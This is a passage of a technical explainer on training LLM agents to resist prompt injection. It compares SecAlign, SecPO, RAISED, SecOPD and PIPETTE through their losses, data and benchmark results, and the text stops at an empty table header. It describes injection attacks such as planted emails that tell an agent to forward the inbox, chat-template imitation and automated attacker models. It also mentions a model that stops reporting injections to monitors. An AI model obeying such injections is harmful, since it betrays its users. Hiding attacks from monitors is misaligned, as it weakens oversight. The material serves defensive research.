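| Undefended model | – | 59.8% | 43.4% | 14.7% |
| text-davinci-003 (SecAlign) | End | 6.2% | 7.9% | 0% |
| The model itself | End | 15.5% | 14.9% | 0% |
| text-davinci-003 | Varied | 15.5% | 10.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | Varied | 57.7% | 56.9% | 7.7% |
| The model itself (SecAlign++) | Varied | 84.5% | 79.5% | 1.9% |

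Either change alone raised benign utility only to 15.5%. Training on answers from GPT-5, a far more capable model than Llama-3.3-70B, gave lower utility and a higher ASR than training on Llama's own answers. The researchers think an unfamiliar style diverts training from security to imitation. All of these versions used the DPO loss, so the choice of training examples alone accounts for the range in utility from 6.2% to 84.5%.

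### From recipes to tool use

Meta-SecAlign's training data contains no tool calls, web pages or multi-step tasks. One example asks for an omelette recipe, with an injected question about the history of yoga. Yet the defended 70B model also resisted injections in agent tests. On InjecAgent, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time, compared with 53.8% for the undefended model. On WASP, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, the share of attacks that got the agent to start on the attacker's task fell from 20.2% to 1.2%, while benign utility fell only from 62.2% to 59.5%. The share of WASP runs in which the attacker's goal was fully met also fell to 0%, but this is weak evidence because it was just 2.4% with the undefended model.

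The input role may explain this. If the model has learned to ignore instructions in messages with that role, the rule should carry over from a recipe request to an inbox search, provided the developer assigns the role correctly. Training with Meta-SecAlign also did no measured harm on tasks where a tool output is supposed to change the agent's next step, as in the password example, although the rule might be expected to hurt there. AgentDyn has 60 such tasks, and when Chen and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-27B on them for SecPO, the training raised benign utility from 71.7% to 76.7%, a difference of three tasks, which is too small to show a benefit.

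The rise in AgentDojo utility on the 70B model should be interpreted with more caution. The undefended model often failed to produce a usable tool call or kept restarting its calls, and defensive training removed both problems. The researchers don't know why, and they describe the gain as specific to this model. On Qwen3-4B, Qwen3.6-27B and Llama 4 Scout, benign utility fell by one to two points.

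This general improvement accounts for part of the gain under attack. Under attack, the undefended 70B model completed 27% fewer tasks (U fell from 59.8% to a U_atk of 43.4%), while the defended model completed only 6% fewer. If the defended model had also completed 27% fewer, its U_atk would have been about 61% instead of 79.5%. So roughly half of the 36-point gain in U_atk comes from better tool use, and the other half from a smaller drop under attack. If the scoring excludes runs that also served the attacker, counting them would raise the undefended model's U_atk by at most 14.7 points, which would still leave a large gain.

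The test setup may also have contributed to these results. The SecPO paper reports that its AgentDojo tests, following Meta-SecAlign's, used an extra defence that repeats the user's request during the run.

The transfer was much weaker on DTaP-Bench, a set of harder agent tasks with stronger injections. On 1,838 of its cases, Chen and colleagues found that Meta-SecAlign lowered the ASR of Qwen3.6-27B only from 50.8% to 45.9%, while U_atk rose from 65.8% to 70.0%. The defended model's two scores add up to 115.9%, so at least 15.9% of its runs completed both the user's task and the attacker's. These injections were fixed in advance, and Meta-SecAlign does even worse against attackers who adapt to it.

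### Where the probability goes

Another weakness of preference training is that the DPO loss depends only on the margin. In the earlier calculation, the preferred answer gained 5 in log-probability, the rejected one lost 15, and the margin was 2. If the preferred answer instead loses 10 and the rejected one loses 30, the margin is still 2 and the loss is still 0.13, but the model is now about 22,000 times less likely to write the preferred answer than when training began. Because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, the probability these two lose goes to text outside the triple. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) makes the general point that training can keep lowering the loss whatever happens to the preferred answer.

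*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls it likelihood displacement when the preferred answers become less likely even as the loss steadily falls. This is benign if the probability moves to equally good answers, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) recounts a catastrophic case in which a small Gemma model at first refused a request to help a terrorist group infiltrate a government agency, but complied after DPO training moved probability away from its refusals.

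Ordinary preference training often lowers the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected answer. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites 11 papers on DPO's tendency to push both towards zero, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) found large falls for both on test data as well as in training. The severity varies. In a vision-language model studied in *ACPO* (2026), the preferred answer's term in the margin rose early in training and then declined to about +2, while the rejected answer's term fell to −25. A positive term means the preferred answer was still likelier than in the reference model, but nearly all of the margin came from pushing the rejected answer down.

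The preferred answer can lose probability even while training pushes it up, because the probabilities of both answers depend on the same weights. If the model represents the two answers in similar ways, pushing the rejected one down can also lower the preferred one, and several of these papers link displacement to pairs that are too similar. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) summarises a second explanation from Ren and Sutherland, who found that the push against rejected answers dominates training and concentrates probability on whichever token was already the most likely.

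SecAlign's usual pairs should be fairly safe on the first account, since a prime-number function and a sentence about dinosaurs have little in common. Triples built from agent runs would be riskier. In the password example, both answers are tool calls and may open with the same tokens. Those tokens contribute equally to the two log-probabilities and cancel out of the margin, so the loss does not directly train the model to keep making tool calls. Ren and Sutherland's account suggests that training could also shift probability toward the undefended model's most likely output after an injection, which may be another wording of what the attacker asked for.

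No published study appears to have demonstrated likelihood displacement in a defence against prompt injection. In the closest measurement, on Llama-7B, Chen and colleagues report that SecAlign lowered the probability of the attacker's answers without affecting that of the preferred ones, but this was one small model with single-question training data. For Llama-3.1-8B, the SecPO paper plots only the rejected answers, whose log-probability fell to about −400 under DPO, so it doesn't show what happened to the preferred ones. The empty replies from the 70B SecAlign model look like a case in which probability went to neither answer. But DPO with varied positions and the model's own answers brought utility to 84.5%, so the DPO loss can't be the whole explanation.

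Developers can guard against displacement by removing pairs that are too similar or by adding a supervised term that rewards the preferred answer directly. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* reports that such a term largely prevented the decline, although the model still lost ability on tasks outside its training. The added term might also weaken the defence. In the SecAlign experiments, GCG succeeded 34% of the time against Llama-7B trained with ORPO, which combines supervised training with a mild penalty on the rejected answer, compared with 15% under DPO. ORPO differs from DPO in other ways, so this is only weak evidence. Developers can check for displacement in a particular defence with little extra work by recording both log-probabilities, which DPO already computes at every training step.

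## Training the model to act as if the injection were absent

SecAlign's DPO loss measures change relative to the undefended model's behaviour on the injected input, which is the behaviour the developer wants to remove. SecPO and RAISED, two defences from October 2026, instead use the undefended model's behaviour on the clean input as their standard. Both are designed to make the model respond to an injected context as it would if the injection were absent.

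### The clean-behaviour target

Chen and colleagues derive this standard in SecPO from two requirements on an ideal defended model, which they call the oracle. Write $\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)$ for the probabilities that the oracle gives to every possible output on input *x*, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the undefended model. For security, an injection must not change the oracle's output probabilities, so $\pi^*(\cdot \mid x_{\text{inj}}) = \pi^*(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})$. For usefulness, the oracle must match the undefended model when there is no attack, so $\pi^*(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})$. Together these give

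$$\pi^*(\cdot \mid x_{\text{inj}}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

The developer can compute the right-hand side without an oracle, which nobody has, by running the undefended model on the clean input. Both are available during training because the developer makes each injected example by adding text to a clean one. In the password example, the developer would start with an inbox search that returns only the confirmation code and record the probabilities that the undefended model gives to each next token. They would then insert the stranger's email and train a second copy of the model to give the same probabilities. This works only in training, because after release the stranger's email is already in the mailbox and no clean copy exists.

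Dhouib and colleagues, who developed RAISED, apply the same goal to whole runs. A perfectly defended model's utility under attack (U_atk) would equal the undefended model's benign utility, and its attack success rate (ASR) would equal the rate at which the undefended model does the attacker's task by accident. By this standard, RAISED recovered about four-fifths of the utility that Gemma had lost to injections on AgentDojo.

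Whatever the developer removes to make the clean version counts as the injection, because the formula doesn't define an attack. Everything left in counts as legitimate, including the password service's message telling the agent to fetch a code. The training examples therefore determine which instructions the model learns to follow.

The target also assumes that the injection leaves the needed information in place. If a training injection overwrote the confirmation code, the target would still favour the correct code, and training would reward the defended model for guessing a code it could no longer see. SecPO and RAISED avoid this by only adding text to the original content. Real attackers can also replace content, as in the AgentDojo task where the bill is overwritten. The agent should stop in that case, but the clean-behaviour target is to pay the original bill.

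### SecPO changes the reference

DPO has a known equivalent in reinforcement learning. Under ideal conditions, minimising its loss gives the same model as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x_{\text{inj}}, y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{inj}})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{inj}})\big)$$

where *r* is a reward for secure answers. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 when they are identical. The second term penalises the model for moving away from the reference. In ordinary preference training this is sensible, because the reference is a competent model that the developer doesn't want to damage. Here the reference is an undefended model reading the stranger's email, and it may well forward the inbox. The reward pulls the model towards entering the code while the penalty pulls it back towards obeying the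 stranger.

SecPO replaces this reference with the clean-behaviour target. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SecPO}} = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,\big(D(y_w) - D(y_l)\big), \qquad D(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x_{\text{inj}}) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

where $y_w$ is again the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The only difference from DPO is that the frozen model reads the clean input when it scores the two answers. (The full SecPO recipe also trains on stronger attacks.)

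The effect of the change depends on how much each injection sways the undefended model. Chen and colleagues measure this with the preference shift

$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x_{\text{inj}})} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x_{\text{clean}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x_{\text{clean}})}$$

which is large when the injection moves the undefended model from the right answer towards the attacker's. The SecPO margin is the DPO margin minus βΔ. Since the frozen model never changes, both losses push the weights in the same direction on any one example and differ only in how hard they push. The size of a push is proportional to σ(−*m*), so the ratio of SecPO's push to DPO's is

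$$\frac{\sigma(-m_{\text{SecPO}})}{\sigma(-m_{\text{DPO}})} = \frac{1+e^{m_{\text{DPO}}}}{1+e^{m_{\text{DPO}}-\beta\Delta}}$$

Suppose the DPO margin on the password example has reached 1 and the scaled shift βΔ is 2. The SecPO margin is then −1. The weight on the example is 0.27 under DPO and 0.73 under SecPO, so its gradient is about 2.7 times as large under SecPO. If the injection hadn't affected the undefended model, Δ would be 0 and the two losses would be the same.

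The gap widens as training goes on. With the same scaled shift of 2, the ratio rises from 1.8 at a DPO margin of 0 to 6.6 at a margin of 4, where DPO has nearly stopped learning from the example. DPO stops early because its loss falls even when training has only undone the injection's effect. Once the defended model prefers the code over the forwarding call as strongly as the undefended model did in the clean context, the DPO margin is already 2 and the loss is 0.13, while the SecPO margin is 0 and the loss is still 0.69.

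The factor differs between examples, so SecPO concentrates training on the injections that work and isn't equivalent to DPO with a higher learning rate. Chen and colleagues observed larger factors for injections that demand one definite output than for open-ended ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, with the same data in the same order, the average log-probability of the rejected answers fell to about −700 under SecPO and −400 under DPO. The weights moved only slightly further from their starting point under SecPO (1.33, compared with 1.19 under DPO).

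However, SecPO doesn't train the model to match the target exactly, because the loss keeps falling as the model separates the two answers further, even after the model has recovered the preference it has without the injection. The proof that SecPO is equivalent to the reward objective assumes that the preference labels are random, with odds set by the reward. In the training data, the answer to the user's task is always labeled as preferred, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown the assumption to hold. With fixed labels, the loss never reaches a minimum, so how close the model stays to the target depends partly on when training stops. SecPO also updates the model in the same direction as DPO on each example, so the preferred answer can still lose probability along with the rejected one.

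Another weak point of SecPO is that it never trains the defended model on clean inputs. Chen and colleagues argue that if training makes the model insensitive to injections, its good behaviour on injected inputs carries over to clean ones. Their tests support this. When they used the same training attacks and changed only the loss, Qwen3.6-27B averaged 88.5% on six general benchmarks with DPO and 89.1% with SecPO, compared with 88.9% for the undefended model. Replacing DPO with SecPO also cut the success of adaptive attacks by a factor of 2.4 to 4.6 across the two models they tested.

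### RAISED copies a clean run token by token

RAISED uses self-distillation and needs no rejected answer. A frozen copy of the undefended model acts as the teacher, and a second copy, the student, learns to reproduce the teacher's output probabilities. The frozen copy also generates the training data.

It first generates a small simulated world with a record of the world's state, three to six tools written as working Python functions, a user request, and a program that checks whether the request has been met. A typical task takes three to eight tool calls, with later calls depending on earlier outputs. The frozen model then tries to solve the task. For tasks that change something, Dhouib and colleagues keep the run only if the check fails on the starting state and passes on the final one. For tasks that only look something up, they check the final answer.

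Next, the frozen model writes injections for some of the tool outputs in the successful run. It is given the tool output and the attacker's goal, but not the user's request or the full solution, much as a real outsider would be. If the attack needs extra tools, the developers add them to both the clean and injected versions so that the tools don't reveal the attack. They repeat the process until they have 10,000 runs for each model.

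The developers chose tasks to prevent the failure in the password example, where a defended agent stops because the next step comes from a tool output. In many of the tasks, the agent can finish only by acting on such directions. A tool output may contain a step that the user never mentioned, an error message may identify the correct record, or an action that looked complete may come back as pending. In 30% of their requests for tasks where a tool supplies the missing step, the developers ask for directions that resemble an injection, such as an official-sounding notice. A student that rejected everything worded like a command would fail to match the teacher on these runs.

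The student minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\sum_{i}\mathrm{KL}\big(q_i\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid h'_i)\big), \qquad h'_i\in\{h_i,\tilde h_i\}$$

Here τ is a run, and *i* indexes the tokens the model wrote in it. $q_i$ is the teacher's next-token distribution in the clean run. The student's history $h'_i$ is the clean history $h_i$ in half of the training examples and the version with injections, $\tilde h_i$, in the other half. The teacher's probabilities are the same in both cases.

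Suppose the agent has just searched the inbox, and the teacher assigns a probability of 0.9 to the token that begins the call to enter the code and 0.1 to everything else. If the stranger's email lowers the student's probability for that token to 0.3, the KL divergence is 0.79. The divergence falls to 0 when the student's probability returns to 0.9. Supervised training would keep pushing the probability towards 1, which changes the model even where it already behaves as intended.

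On a clean run, the student starts out identical to the teacher, so the initial loss is essentially 0. Once training on the injected half of the data has changed the weights, the clean half penalises any change in ordinary behaviour. SecPO lacks this direct safeguard for usefulness.

Storing probabilities for the whole vocabulary would take too much space, so Dhouib and colleagues keep the teacher's probabilities for the 256 most likely tokens at each position and combine the rest, which usually total around 0.00001. The files for 10,000 runs take about 15 GB per model.

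When training uses stored runs, the student always continues from text that the teacher wrote in a clean run, so it is never trained to recover from its own mistakes. If an injection causes the released model to make one wrong tool call, it is then in a situation that its training didn't include.

### How much each loss changes ordinary answers

Dhouib and colleagues measured how far defensive training shifts a model's ordinary behaviour. They trained three copies of Gemma, each with a different loss, for 313 steps on the same 5,000 tool-using runs with injections. The test set was 500 questions about science, trivia and arithmetic, with no tools or attacks. They excluded any question that the undefended model answered incorrectly or that might provoke a refusal. They then gave each trained model the undefended model's answers and compared the two models' next-token probabilities at every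 position.

| Loss | Forward KL, 5,000 runs | Reverse KL, 5,000 runs | Forward KL, 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.044 | 0.055 | 0.0609 |
| DPO | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.0370 |
| Self-distillation | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0016 |

Self-distillation shifted the model 44 times less than supervised training and 29 times less than DPO, as measured by forward KL, which averages over the undefended model's probabilities (reverse KL averages over the trained model's). The self-distilled model's most likely next token was the same as the undefended model's at 99.3% of positions.

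The ranking is unsurprising, since self-distillation is the only loss that directly minimises the forward KL on clean runs. The match also carried over from tool-using runs to plain questions, which is more informative than the ranking.

Dhouib and colleagues say they haven't shown that this drift makes the model less useful. Their other results suggest a link, but not a simple one. When they increased SecAlign++ training on another model, Nemotron, from 313 to 625 steps, its score on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, fell from 64.6 to 13.4, while its score on HumanEval, another programming test, barely changed, going from 86.0 to 86.8. A drift figure averaged over all tokens can't predict which abilities will suffer.

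The researchers also measured how close each model comes to the clean-behaviour target under attack. On 88 pairs of clean and injected AgentDojo contexts, they compared each model's predictions after the injection with the undefended model's predictions without it. The KL divergence was 0.338 for the undefended Gemma, 0.062 for SecAlign++ and 0.011 for RAISED. On 72 of the pairs, they also checked whether the model began the attacker's tool call. The undefended model did so in 62.5% of them, SecAlign++ in 13.9% and RAISED in 12.5%. RAISED's divergence was less than a fifth of SecAlign++'s, but it began only one fewer of the attacker's calls. Average divergence is therefore a poor measure of how a model behaves at the few tokens where it commits to an action.

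### Separating the loss from the data

RAISED differs from SecAlign++ in both its loss and its training data, so comparing the two methods can't show whether the loss or the data helps. To separate these effects, Dhouib and colleagues also trained on Glaive, a public set of synthetic tool-using conversations, into which they inserted instructions from unrelated examples. All results below are for Gemma, and those for the trained models are averages over three training runs.

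| Data | Loss | AgentDojo U | AgentDojo ASR | AgentDyn U | AgentDyn ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Undefended | 84.5% | 39.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| Glaive | Supervised | 73.2% | 0.5% | 17.5% | 1.5% |
| Glaive | DPO | 79.1% | 1.8% | 48.6% | 2.3% |
| Glaive | Self-distillation | 80.1% | 1.1% | 55.5% | 2.1% |
| Self-generated | DPO | 82.2% | 1.0% | 55.6% | 1.6% |
| Self-generated | Self-distillation (RAISED) | 83.5% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 1.6% |

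Every trained model resists these static attacks almost equally well, so the choice of loss and data mostly affects usefulness. The difference in usefulness is clearest on AgentDyn, where tool outputs often contain directions that the agent should follow. The supervised model has an ASR of 1.5% there but completes only 17.5% of the tasks when there is no attack.

The training data affect utility about as much as the loss does. On Glaive, replacing DPO with self-distillation raises AgentDyn utility by 6.9 points. Keeping DPO but replacing Glaive with the self-generated runs raises it by 7.0. On the self-generated data, self-distillation scores 4.4 points higher than DPO, a difference of two to three of AgentDyn's 60 tasks. This advantage is uncertain because single training runs varied by about that much, with standard deviations of 3.4 points for DPO and 2.4 for self-distillation.

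The benefit of the self-generated data depends on steering the model towards tasks that require acting on tool outputs, as well as on having the model write the data. Without this steering, RAISED's utility fell to 80.8% on AgentDojo and 56.7% on AgentDyn, close to the results with Glaive. A developer using another loss should therefore gain from adding such tasks, as the DPO results suggest.

This experiment compares benign utility and ASR but not U_atk, so it shows which parts of the recipe preserve usefulness when there is no attack, but not which part lets the model finish more tasks under attack.

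### Earlier consistency training and SecOPD

The basic method, consistency training, is older than these defences. A developer adds an irrelevant cue to a prompt and trains the model to respond as it would without the cue. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to jailbreaks and to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It compared training for consistent outputs with training for consistent internal activations. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, training on outputs defended better against jailbreaks. Training on activations had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests.

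They also point out that the model supplies its own targets, so nobody has to write ideal answers, and the developer can generate new ones whenever the model changes. Stale targets were part of the problem when SecAlign trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on answers from text-davinci-003. But this earlier work used single prompts, in which the whole cue is irrelevant. Agents face a harder problem because the tool output that contains the injection may also contain directions they need.

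*SecOPD*, from August 2026, uses the clean-behaviour target on answers that the model writes during training. The student reads the injected input and writes an answer, and the frozen undefended model scores each token of that answer as if it had read the clean input. The feedback on token $z_t$ is

$$A_t = \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_t\mid x_{\text{clean}}, z_{<t}) - \log\pi_\theta(z_t\mid x_{\text{inj}}, z_{<t})$$

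where $z_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. Suppose the student enters the code and then starts to forward the inbox. It gave a probability of 0.6 to the token that begins the code-entering call, and the frozen model gives it 0.9, so the feedback is +0.4. It gave 0.4 to the token that begins the forwarding call, and the frozen model gives that token 0.0001, so the feedback is −8.3. Training discourages the second call without discouraging the first.

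DPO has no good label for an answer that is partly right and partly wrong. In one SecOPD test, the user asked for an explanation of biodiversity, and the injection was an instruction to add an unrelated sentence. The Meta-SecAlign model gave the explanation and then added the sentence, while the SecOPD model gave only the explanation. SecOPD also avoids the drawback of RAISED's stored runs, because the student gets feedback on its own mistakes. However, SecOPD's training includes no clean inputs to preserve ordinary behaviour.

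SecOPD matched the undefended model's average score of 88.1% on seven benchmarks, but some of its answers got worse. On Minerva Math, its score rose from 92.7% to 94.3%, yet it failed 46 problems that the undefended model had solved. The researchers read these answers and found only four mathematical errors. In 20 cases the model had switched to an unrelated problem or corrupted its final answer, and in 10 it had stopped early. In the remaining 12 the answer was correct but the scoring program rejected its format. These failures look more like abandoning a task than reasoning badly, though the undefended model may have similar lapses on other problems.

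SecOPD's reasoning also never mentions the injection, because the training target comes from the clean context, where there is no attack to mention. The omission could weaken monitoring software that looks for signs of an attack in the model's reasoning, and it leaves the user without a warning. An agent that changed the password and then reported the stranger's email would arguably be more helpful than one that said nothing, but this kind of training discourages the report.

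### A copy keeps the original's mistakes

The training target is the undefended model's behaviour on clean input, which includes its errors, as RAISED and SecPO both acknowledge. RAISED trains only on successful runs, so it doesn't train the model on its failures, but it doesn't correct them either. SecPO uses the undefended model's answer to the clean input as the preferred answer, whether or not it is right.

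The same applies to unsafe behavior that occurs without an attacker. If the undefended agent tends to put private details into emails where they don't belong, a defended model that imitates it perfectly will too.

Training a model to act as if the injection were absent can restore the ability that an injection takes away, but by design it adds no new ability. This limit matters most for weak agents. Nemotron completes only 25.0% of AgentDyn tasks without an attack, so even if training made it behave exactly the same under attack, it would still fail three-quarters of them.

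Training can still add ability by accident, as when Gemma scored higher on WorkBench after RAISED. Practice on similar tasks is a doubtful explanation for that gain, because the loss provides no training signal on a clean run if the student already matches its teacher. SecAlign++ raised the score even more without training on any tool calls, and neither Nemotron nor a newer Qwen model improved noticeably on WorkBench with RAISED. The gain may be a side effect of defensive training that is specific to Gemma.

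A developer could try to raise the limit by copying a stronger model, but the Meta-SecAlign experiment with GPT-5's answers suggests that this can reduce both usefulness and security. Improving the agent before defending it is probably safer, because the clean behaviour it learns to copy will already be better.

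## Which attacks the model is trained on, and how it is rewarded

The losses in the last two sections all use injected examples in training. A model may learn to ignore these injections and still obey a different kind. Researchers therefore try to train on strong and varied attacks, a practice known as adversarial training.

### Where training attacks come from

Fixed templates, like those in StruQ and SecAlign, are the easiest source of training attacks. According to *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on them learns the styles it was shown, so an attacker can evade the defense by rewriting the same request in another style, for instance as a plain statement with no command in it.

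The model being defended can also write the injections, as in RAISED. Its text is more natural and varied than a template's, but it isn't searching for its own weak points.

Automated attackers do search for them. In one approach, a second language model writes an injection, gets feedback on the target's response, and revises. This has to be repeated for every example. The other approach uses reinforcement learning to train a single attacker model across many tasks, after which it can write thousands of injections. For each task, the attacker writes a group of candidates, and the developer runs the undefended agent on each one. A candidate's reward *r* is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. Its advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages it, is

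$$A = \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of six candidates succeeds, it gets an advantage of about 2.24 and each failure gets −0.45. If all six fail, the attacker learns nothing from them. The developer saves every injection that succeeded at any point, and the collection becomes training data for the agent.

### A better attacker, a weaker defence

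One would expect an attacker that breaks more tasks to supply better training data, and in PIPETTE, He and colleagues tested this with two existing attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. They ran each for 250 training steps on 560 pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal, all from AgentDyn, and then trained agents on the successful injections. Some agents were trained with supervised learning to copy the undefended model's actions from a clean run. Others were trained with reinforcement learning, attempting the tasks themselves and receiving a reward.

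The researchers tested the agents on 40 AgentDojo cases with three attacks that were absent from training. One was ChatInject, a static attack that imitates chat-template markers. The other two were adaptive searches with about 250 attempts per case: TAP, and a genetic search that develops new injections from promising earlier ones. The ASRs below are the highest of the three attacks' rates. The last column is for PIPETTE's own attacker.

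| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B** | | | |
| Training tasks broken | 33.39% | 68.75% | 70.54% |
| Injections collected | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| ASR after reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| ASR after supervised training | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | |
| Training tasks broken | 25.18% | 27.32% | 41.07% |
| Injections collected | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
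| ASR after reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| ASR after supervised training | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke twice as many training tasks as RL-Hammer, yet reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks left a higher ASR, 47.5% (19 of 40 cases) compared with 27.5% (11 of 40) for RL-Hammer's. With so few cases, each rate has a margin of error of about 15 points, and a second training run might change both. The other three comparisons between RL-Hammer and PISmith differ by one or two cases, and one of them favours PISmith. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that more successful attacks make better training data, but it's weak evidence that they make worse data.

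The 40 cases are also unusually hard. He and colleagues chose them from cases in which static attacks had already broken the undefended Qwen3-4B, preferring those where the agent had also completed the user's task. The ASRs therefore don't estimate how often attacks would succeed on AgentDojo as a whole. For Llama, it is unclear whether reinforcement learning on the two older attackers' data helped at all. The genetic search broke the undefended Llama in only 17.5% of these cases, less than the worst-case rates of 25.0% and 27.5% after training. ChatInject may account for the difference, since it succeeded against the undefended Llama in 30.5% of a larger set of 420 cases.

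Supervised training gave lower attack success rates (ASRs) than reinforcement learning but reduced usefulness more. Llama's benign utility (U) on AgentDojo fell from 40.2% to 15.5% after supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks, and to 29.9% after reinforcement learning. Some of the apparent security may come from the agent completing fewer tasks of any kind.

### Many wordings, few strategies

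He and colleagues suspect that the attackers keep reusing a few strategies. Once an attacker succeeds by claiming the user's task is already finished, it can earn the full reward by making the same claim in other tasks. An agent trained on thousands of these injections would then encounter only a few ways of being misled. Both attackers have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it could satisfy such a measure by changing letter case or adding irrelevant text.

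To measure variety of strategy, a language model first describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out task details such as names and account numbers. The researchers convert each description into a vector and look for a small set of basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce all of them:

$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\ \tfrac12\lVert X-D\Gamma\rVert_F^2+\alpha\lVert\Gamma\rVert_{1,1}$$

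The columns of *X* are the description vectors, the 32 columns of *D* are the basic strategies, and Γ gives the amount of each strategy in each description. The second term pushes most entries of Γ to zero, so that each injection uses only a few strategies. A second language model grades how well the strategies in *D* explain a new injection, from 0 (unfamiliar) to 1 (fully explained).

If an attacker keeps discovering strategies, its collection should explain unseen attacks increasingly well. On ChatInject, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 for Qwen3-4B and 0.35 for Llama, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the first 50 steps. These results support the suspicion that extra successes added little variety, but they don't show that lack of variety caused the higher ASR. Nobody has checked the grader against human judgement, and the researchers don't claim to have found the only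 cause.

PIPETTE's attacker earns an extra reward for a successful injection that the known strategies explain poorly. PIPETTE rebuilds the set of known strategies every 25 steps and keeps the old ones, so the attacker can't earn the extra reward again by returning to an earlier strategy. The attacker's score on ChatInject reached about 0.60 for Qwen3-4B and 0.77 for Llama, and training on its attacks gave the lowest ASR in all four settings. But this attacker also broke the most tasks and collected the most injections, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

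The same team's other paper describes a related defence called RETA and adds two pieces of evidence. In the first experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on both fixed templates and attacks generated by RL-Hammer. The generated attacks clustered around two patterns. After training, the average ASR across unseen static attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the ASR for one family of these attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

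In the second, they split an attacker's training into five phases and trained a new agent on the attacks from each. When the attacker was rewarded for variety, ASR under ChatInject fell from 50% for the agent trained on first-phase attacks to 20% for the agent trained on last-phase attacks. Without that reward, it rose from 20% to 25%. The trends suggest that rewarding variety helps, but the two runs started 30 points apart and ended only five points apart.

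### One reward for a whole run

The attacks are half of the training problem in reinforcement learning, and the reward is the other half. He and colleagues' basic reward for an attacked run is

$$R = u\,(1-a)$$

where *u* is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and *a* is 1 if it completes the attacker's. The agent has to change the password and keep the inbox private to get a reward of 1.

Suppose that in a group of six runs, one agent completes the user's task and resists the injection, two forward the inbox, and three stop when they see the stranger's email. The successful run gets an advantage of 2.24 and the other five get −0.45. Training applies each run's advantage to every token in that run, so in the five failed runs it discourages the correct search of the inbox as much as the forwarding call or the decision to stop. The agent may learn to avoid reading and using tool outputs,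 even though the mistake came one step later.

He and colleagues suspect that such rewards teach agents to give up, and offer this as a possible explanation for lost utility, but they don't count how often agents abort. *R* doesn't directly reward giving up, because stopping earns 0, the same as obeying the attacker. Agents trained with *R* would have to learn to abort through badly assigned blame. A reward for blocking attacks alone would be far worse, since an agent could earn the full reward by always stopping.

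### Assigning credit to tokens

PIPETTE's remedy uses information that is available only in training, where the developer knows which text is the injection. The agent first writes its response normally. The same model then scores each token of that response twice, once after guidance to ignore the injection and once after guidance to follow it. With $H'$ for the injected context and $g^+$ and $g^-$ for the safe and unsafe guidance, token $y_j$ gets the score

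$$r_j=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid H',g^+,y_{<j})}{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid H',g^-,y_{<j})}$$

and the advantage

$$A_j=A_{\text{run}}+0.1\;\mathrm{clip}(r_j-b,\,-2,\,2)$$

where *b* is the average score in the batch and the clip function limits the result to between −2 and 2. This is a form of self-distillation, since the model with guidance teaches the model without it. Using two guidance texts of the same form helps to cancel changes that come merely from adding text to the prompt. And because the teacher sees the injection, unlike SecOPD's, the agent can learn to point it out.

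Suppose the agent enters the code and then forwards the inbox, and the run's overall advantage is −0.45. The token that begins the code-entering call might have a probability of 0.9 under the safe guidance and 0.3 under the unsafe one. Its score is then 1.1, and if *b* is 0, its advantage rises to −0.34. The token that begins the forwarding call might have probabilities of 0.001 and 0.8, respectively. Its score is then −6.7, which the clip limits to −2, so its advantage falls to −0.65. Training therefore discourages the forwarding call about twice as strongly as the correct code-entering call.

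The adjustment cannot exceed 0.2 in this setup, which is small compared with the 2.24 for a lone success. It is also unclear how well the adjustment discourages stopping, because neither guidance text includes an instruction to stop. A token that ends the run may be about equally unlikely under both texts, which would give it a score near zero.

PIPETTE also has the agent reason before it acts. The agent checks whether the latest tool output tries to redirect it, and whether each planned tool call serves the user's task. A language model judges these checks and adds to the reward. When He and colleagues added the parts one at a time on Qwen3-4B, with ChatInject as the attack, they got these results:

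| Training | ASR | U_atk | U |
|---|---|---|---|
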